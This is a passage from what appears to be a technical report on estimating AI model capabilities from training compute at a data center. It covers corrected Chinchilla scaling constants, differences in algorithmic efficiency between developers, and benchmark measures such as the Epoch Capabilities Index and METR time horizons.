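Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in one of their charts, then repeated the fit. The original team's software had stopped before it found the best values, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The original fit also gave margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published paper made things worse by rounding β to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file.

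Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For the same three amounts of compute, they give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.59 | 9.8 | 1.893 | 0.076 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 24 | 1.872 | 0.055 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 | 55 | 1.857 | 0.040 |

At 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.088, more than the loss changes across either table. The optimal ratio at that scale is about 100 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 16 with the corrected ones, which is close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and got from their other two methods. But extra compute reduces the loss above the floor by roughly similar proportions in both fits, 42% across the first table and 47% across the second.

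The recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this did not meaningfully change the ratio.

Predictions of loss at frontier scale are less reliable because they extrapolate so far. The largest models behind the original fit had about 16 billion parameters. Training one on 500 billion tokens, about the most used in any of those runs, would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the central estimate for the hypothetical site. Chinchilla, which the team trained to test the result, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as those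 from the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most extreme alternatives. Typical differences would be smaller, and part of the spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit.

The fit also depends on the choice of runs. If a researcher always increases model size and the amount of training text together, they can't tell from the fit which of them reduced the loss. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the constant A for models trained on Wikipedia was 239 with one selection of runs and 4.26 million with another. A different formula may help. The one in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error of the most distant predictions to about a sixth when fitted to a restricted set of runs, but barely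 reduced it when fitted to the full set.

### Newer ways of training

Developers often train a model on far more text than the best split calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for instance, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. The formula still works for such models, according to earlier research cited in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). With the corrected constants, training at ten times the best ratio of tokens to parameters raises the loss only as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.6.

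Repeated text is a bigger problem for anyone who starts from a FLOP count, since a token costs the same compute the second time but teaches the model less. Qin and colleagues replace D in the formula with:

effective tokens = fresh tokens + η × repeated or paraphrased tokens

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the developer repeats the text more. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition is worth at most about four times the original text. The fit implies a lower limit for larger models, but they trained none above 600 million parameters.

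Mixture-of-experts models need extra terms, because each token uses only some of the parameters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* uses:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ × N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters, and S is the sparsity, which is higher when each token uses a smaller part of the model. The other letters are fitted constants. For the largest models, which the researchers left out of the fit, the typical error was between 0.0002 and 0.0037. Sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget, so an outsider who knows the FLOP but not the sparsity can't calculate the loss. Other design choices also affect the loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a law with five factors and tests it on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

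### Why loss is of little use to an outsider

Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses. To compare loss with test scores, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson therefore had to calculate each model's loss from its size and training data.

Published losses wouldn't be comparable anyway, because each developer measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens in its own way. If one company's tokens are 10% longer on average, its loss per token is 10% higher for equally good predictions. That would raise a loss of 1.87 to 2.06, a change about five times as large as the whole range in the second table. Differences in the text also affect loss. Qin and colleagues' constants for ordinary training, with E = 1.35, give a loss of about 1.44 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This doesn't show that their small models were trained with a better method than Chinchilla, since the text and tokens were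 different and the extrapolation is enormous.

Researchers often divide total loss by the number of bytes of text to make models with different tokenizers comparable. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this only partly works. Two tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, gave results 0.88 bits per byte apart for models that had learned nothing. Among models from an earlier study, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, loss per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four tests, although the scores were noisy.

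Even with the same text and tokens, the model with the lower loss doesn't always do better on tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found similar reversals among models that differed in a single training setting, though models with lower loss usually did better.

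Reinforcement learning is a more basic limitation. It trains a model to succeed at tasks, so the improvement doesn't appear in a formula for predicting text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a separate curve for the share of problems a model solves:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depends on the method, which can't be inferred from a FLOP count. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

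Pre-training loss still gives some information about how the finished model will perform. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pre-training loss predicted its final performance well. To make such a prediction, an outsider would need to know both the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning.

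### How much error this step adds

A developer can predict the loss of a large model by training a series of smaller ones with the same design, data and training methods. The largest typical error in the mixture-of-experts study, 0.0037, would be equivalent to a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 in compute near 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which Chinchilla constants apply. That is a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16 in base-10 logarithms, similar to the errors for IT power and utilization. This estimate assumes that the developer's test runs come reasonably close to the final scale, since errors grow quickly with longer extrapolations.

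An outsider usually doesn't know the training recipe, which causes most of the error in estimating loss from compute. The same FLOP could go into a sparse model trained on fresh text or a dense one trained on repeated text, with very different results. Since loss is also hard to interpret, an observer may do better to relate compute directly to test scores, as Zhang and colleagues do. This avoids having to compare tokens and texts, but the observer still has to allow for differences in how much capability developers get from the same compute.

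## Differences in algorithmic efficiency

Developers differ in algorithmic efficiency because they use different algorithms, data and post-training. Researchers measure the difference by plotting capability against training compute for each set of methods. Better methods shift the curve to the left, since a model then needs less compute to reach any given capability. The size of this horizontal shift is the compute-efficiency gain:

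efficiency gain = compute needed with the old methods ÷ compute needed with the new methods

If the old methods need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new ones need 2 × 10²⁴, the efficiency gain is 5. Multiplying a model's training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to match the model with the old methods. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods is therefore equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with the old ones, as long as the gain is still 5 at that scale.

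People often confuse the yearly rate at which efficiency improves with the spread in efficiency between models trained at about the same time. An observer who knew a lab's efficiency some months ago needs the yearly rate to update that figure. Without an earlier figure, the observer needs the spread, and even knowing the yearly rate exactly would not help.

### How fast efficiency improves

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% range for this annual reduction is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

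The study couldn't separate better algorithms from better data, but this hardly matters to someone observing a data center from outside, who can see neither. A more serious weakness is that it assumed all developers were equally efficient at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can distort the result. The estimated rate of progress is too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, because some of the gains from their methods are attributed to compute, and too high if those developers use little compute. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI that this criticism is potentially devastating and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

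Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem. They combined 38 tests into one capability score and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

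yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of about 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest well-known estimate. It measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. For each of several levels on a combined test score, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line implies a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and a weighted average of the lines implies almost 60-fold. Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers already know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output.

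Scher's method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so one estimate that is far too low can set the trend. Scher initially found that efficiency improved about 200-fold a year, partly because a couple of models had wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. Even after corrections, the individual trend lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One critic who called the method unreliable nevertheless predicted a 13-fold gain over the following year.

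Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth as much training compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year, although the newer model uses more compute to answer.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by testing individual innovations and adding up their effects. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two innovations, both more helpful at larger scale, made up 88% of that gain when measured logarithmically.

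| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

In his review, Ho found published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains that, with their error bars, ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found that sources differed by an order of magnitude.

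An observer with old information can turn Ho's range into a correction by raising the yearly rate to the power of the number of years elapsed:

| Yearly rate | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50× | 2.7 | 7.1 | 50 |

After six months, the observer should multiply the old efficiency by about 3.2. The result has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the true value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27 in base-10 logarithms. After a year, the 80% range is a factor of 5 either way, and the standard deviation is 0.55. The table is based on steady improvement, so it leaves out the jumps that a new technique can bring when a developer adopts it.

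### How much models of the same date differ

The best evidence on the spread comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted a regression:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

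The log-odds of a score y is ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), after adjusting y for lucky guesses. Under this formula, a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect is progress that all developers share, and the developer effect is a company's lasting advantage. The residual is whatever remains, such as an unusually good recipe for one model. Any of the three effects can be expressed as a multiple of compute:

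efficiency factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the periods' midpoints. But the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, so the data show no shared progress after that.

The residuals varied far more. Among models from the ten main developers, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th, after the regression accounted for developer and date. Two models from the same company, with the same compute and release period, could therefore score 35% and 65%. If the residuals follow a bell curve, 80% of models are within a factor of 6.4 of the median, and the standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude.

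Differences between developers add to this. The table converts the published developer effects into efficiency factors, with small developers set to 1. Each range extends one standard error either way, so it has roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. The ranges don't include uncertainty in the 0.79.

| Developer | Efficiency factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 50–76 |
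| Microsoft | 60 | 47–78 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 14–36 |
| xAI | 13 | 1.5–120 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.3–60 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 4–12 |
| Google | 6 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 5 | 2–11 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1.2–4 |

The estimates are precise for Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models in the data are mostly small. But they are almost useless for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies an observer of a frontier data center would most want to know about.

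Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether a shortage of compute makes developers more efficient. A lab with few chips has more reason to try risky methods that could save compute, while a frontier lab may prefer proven ones, because a failed run costs it much more. Mertens and colleagues found somewhat higher efficiency among developers of smaller models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

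### Errors that inflate the spread

The residual includes all data errors as well as real differences in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, and for large proprietary models they had to rely on one website's estimates of both. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), 15 times the hardware-based estimate given earlier.

The regression's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, also looks wrong. The formula gives that figure when applied to all of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the regression overstates the model's compute by a factor of 19. This may be why DeepSeek, a company known for its efficiency, comes last in the table. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may have the same problem.

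A rough correction is possible, because the squares of the standard deviations of independent errors add up. Suppose the compute figures have a standard deviation of 0.36, the error that Epoch AI found when it estimated compute from test scores. Removing it from 0.63 leaves:

√(0.63² − 0.36²) = 0.52

The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles would then be 21-fold instead of 41-fold. The compute for most open models is known more precisely than this, so the true correction could be smaller.

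Tuning for a particular test also widens the gap in efficiency. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the gap grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, probably because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. A model can therefore be very efficient at one kind of task and ordinary at others.

The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. The spread among today's models could be wider, since developers now differ in how much reasoning training they do as well as in how they pre-train.

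### Why compute can still dominate at the frontier

However, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best-performing models to compute. Efficiency differences of 41-fold or 61-fold are large, but the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold during the period they studied, which is more than any company could have made up for with better methods alone. They conclude that a developer without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind.

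If better methods mainly help developers build smaller, cheaper models, the most capable models will still come from the largest training runs, and observers can focus on the data centers that can host those runs.

However, the exact share attributed to compute depends on the compute figure used for GPT-4.5. The table estimates how much compute and other effects contributed to the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, keeping the other effects fixed.

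| Source of improvement (log-odds) | With 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | With 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is still the main cause in the right-hand column. Mertens and colleagues also ran a check without the website's estimates, and there the conclusion is less secure. In that check, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model of the last period, and it improves on Llama 2 70B by 1.84 in log-odds. Scaling explains about 1.5 of that with its published compute figure but only about 0.5 with the corrected one, in which case better methods must explain the rest.

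Even if the 80 to 90% figure is right, it describes progress over a period when compute grew by a factor of thousands. Two frontier developers at the same date may differ in compute by only a factor of three, in which case a modest difference in efficiency can make the one with less compute more capable. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall capability score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. If the rough figures of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra and 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable are right, Anthropic got almost the same result with about a third of the compute.

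### Better data and distillation

Training data is one source of efficiency that no outsider can see. Ho points out that tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain between OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

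In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Together, the newest text and recipe improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues likewise combined several innovations and got a 7.9-fold gain instead of the expected 21.7-fold. An observer who hears about several new techniques at a lab should therefore not multiply their advertised gains.

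The experiment may overstate the benefit of data for large models. Patel and Han suggest that every bad document harms a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that the developer of a large model would have to repeat it many times.

Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A distilled model looks very efficient because the usual count leaves out the teacher's training. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, for instance, is the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro in Mertens and colleagues' data. Nvidia made it by shrinking a larger model and retraining the smaller one with the larger as teacher. The compute figure in the data, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,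 is far too small to include the larger model's training.

Distillation is limited by the quality of the teacher. Ho notes that a developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but not to exceed them. Access to a rival's stronger model can remove this limit. Observers should therefore be especially careful when judging developers behind the frontier by their data centers, because these developers may be able to learn from models trained in someone else's.

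Some other efficiency gains already enter the calculation when compute is estimated from power. Developers speed up training by using the hardware better, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) warns that people may count such improvements twice. If new software raises utilization from 40 to 60%, the site performs 1.5 times as many useful operations. An observer who has included the higher utilization in the FLOP estimate shouldn't also count it as higher algorithmic efficiency.

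### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better at many tasks, including coding, although Epoch AI believes it took less compute to train. The improvement came mainly from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning on practice problems to teach a model to work step by step.

Epoch AI illustrates the savings from reasoning training with round numbers. A developer using older methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning training, the developer could get equal performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch AI based the tenfold reduction in pre-training on limited data from a few tests, and the gain varies between tests.

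OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 to gain from both scale and better methods, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training needs a large supply of suitable problems and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI put its effort into a smaller model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training.

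The capability scores from Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest an even larger efficiency gain than tenfold. They give GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. With their average k, the extra compute that GPT-4.5's methods would have needed to close the gap is:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) = 28 times

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its efficiency advantage must have been greater than 28-fold if k is right. The k values from the separate Llama families give figures from 16-fold to about 106-fold. Part of the advantage came from letting GPT-5 compute for longer when it answers, and training compute doesn't include that extra computation.

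Even at Ho's upper rate of 50-fold a year, six months would produce only a sevenfold gain. OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, so the reasoning method was older than GPT-4.5. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 therefore largely reflects two recipes that OpenAI had at the same time, and it illustrates the spread in efficiency at one time better than the yearly rate of improvement.

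Someone watching OpenAI's data centers would have had little chance of noticing that the final training run shrank, because total activity was growing. Epoch AI expected the company's R&D compute spending to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also predicted that GPT-6 would again use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from a small post-training budget would run out. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction.

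### Do the gains depend on scale?

So far this section has assumed that the two capability curves are parallel, so a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important methods save a larger proportion in larger runs. They trained small LSTMs, the usual design for language models before 2017, and small versions of the transformers that replaced them. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

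The second change was the better split of compute between model parameters and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. It added a factor of 3.7 at the same scale but would have made little difference to small models. The other innovations included in the analysis together added a factor of only 2.6.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how an advantage that grows with scale affects the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing with scale, so the usual method would show steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything new. In a numerical example from Gundlach and colleagues, modern mixture-of-experts models appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with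 LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers, because their twofold advantage over ordinary transformers is the same at every scale.

The evidence for this view comes from very small experiments. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating the curves by about four orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are sensitive to that difference.

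Mertens and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. If newer methods helped more at large scale, the benefit of extra compute should have grown over time. Their estimate of this benefit rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error. The test provides little evidence about the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, because developers had adopted both before most of the models in the data came out.

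Recent progress is also hard to explain by scale alone. Ho notes that capabilities improved considerably in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data or post-training. He concludes that both explanations are probably partly right.

The dispute matters most for hidden training at small sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that efficiency gains will force governments to keep lowering their compute limits, and could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. If most gains appear only at large scale, both will happen more slowly than the yearly rates suggest. But Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data in tiny models, and distillation is particularly useful for small models, so a small site could still benefit from much of the progress made elsewhere.

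### The range for the hypothetical site

For a leading developer whose methods are unknown, a reasonable illustrative standard deviation for algorithmic efficiency is 0.55. The corrected spread between models from the same developer is 0.52. Including the differences between developers raises the total only to 0.54, because the estimated factors for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI differ by little more than twofold. The true figure could easily be higher, since those four factors are very uncertain and the data are old.

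A standard deviation of 0.55 means the developer's efficiency is within a factor of 5 of the typical value in 80% of cases, and within a factor of 8 in 90%. Efficiency is therefore more uncertain than the run's share of the site, which had a standard deviation of 0.38. Even if the observer knew that the 239 MW site had trained a model with exactly 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 90% range for the model's effective compute would run from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁷.

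An observer who knew the developer's efficiency six months ago can use the much smaller figure of 0.27, but only if the developer still uses the same kind of recipe. For example, someone who measured OpenAI's efficiency from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and multiplied it by the expected factor of 3.2 would have underestimated the efficiency of GPT-5, released that August, by a factor of about nine or more.

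## From model quality to performance on tasks

Knowing that a model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't settle whether it can repair software or break into a network. An observer who wants to know has to choose a test and predict the model's score on it. On most tests, the score follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × log₁₀(C ÷ C₅₀)))

C is the model's effective compute, C₅₀ is the amount at which a model scores 50%, and s sets how steep the curve is. The curve is flat at both ends because nearly every question is too hard for a very weak model and easy for a very strong one, so a moderate improvement changes few answers for either.

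The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives s = 0.79 for the exam MMLU-Pro. The table uses that value to show how a tenfold error in effective compute would change the predicted score.

| Predicted score | Score if true compute is a tenth | Score if true compute is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.5% |

The same error produces a range of scores 38 percentage points wide in the middle of the curve but less than two points wide near the top. Even a narrow range of scores can mean a large difference in practice. If a job takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes 67%.

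At the bottom of the curve, where every model scores near zero on a new test, nobody can tell how much more compute models would need to succeed. Ho and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. They ranked the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests they studied. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name had scored 98% on that tier.

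### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since any single test is informative over only part of the range, researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the capability score that Ho and colleagues developed. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It illustrates the effect of the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4:

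| | WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) | ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The original method found the single set of values that best fitted the scores. In 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for every model and test and allows for some tests being noisier than others. The published ECI is the average of a model's range, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. For recent leading models the interval extends about three points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has a score of 161.1 and an interval of 158.7 to 164.4. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model is measured relative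 to them.

The index uses only test scores, not compute or release dates, so any relation between the index and compute must come from the models themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 family is convenient for examining this relation because Meta trained all three sizes on the same text. The training compute figures here come from the counting formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
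|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |

Across the family, ten times the compute adds about 8 points. Most of the gain is between the two smaller models, but the smallest model's interval is so wide that the curve's shape is uncertain. The average for the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used converts to about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute.

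At 8 ECI points per factor of ten, the factor-of-8 uncertainty in algorithmic efficiency amounts to about 7 points in either direction, or half a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. If the central forecast on a test were 50%, an error of up to 7 ECI points would put the true score between 36 and 64% if scores on the test rise as gradually with ECI as they do on WeirdML, and between 19 and 81% if they rise as steeply as on ARC-AGI.

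### Time horizons

An ECI of 160 has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR, a research group that tests AI models, uses a more concrete scale, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. METR has models attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

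chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

These figures are rough. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone can shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the 15% of tasks that are public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of AI research tasks. The horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. If METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 9 hours, even though the model's results have improved. This happens because a few surprising failures on easy tasks had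 flattened the curve and stretched it to the right.

More long tasks would make time-horizon estimates less uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But as of March, no task in the collection was longer than 30 hours, and models have improved a lot since. Epoch AI found that 5 ECI points once corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, GPT-6 Astra, which is 11 points above Opus 4.6, would have a horizon of about 55 hours, well beyond the longest task.

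*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows that a fitted time horizon can be badly wrong when the test set has too few long tasks. The paper estimated a horizon of 150 minutes for Astra on questions it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how time horizons depend on training compute. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so that training methods stay nearly constant. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a fit with a single slope for both families explains 91% of the variation. The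 lines level off somewhat at the top, possibly because the largest Llama models were trained on too little text for their size. Adjusting for this raises the figure to 95%.

The researchers don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two model families. They also inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

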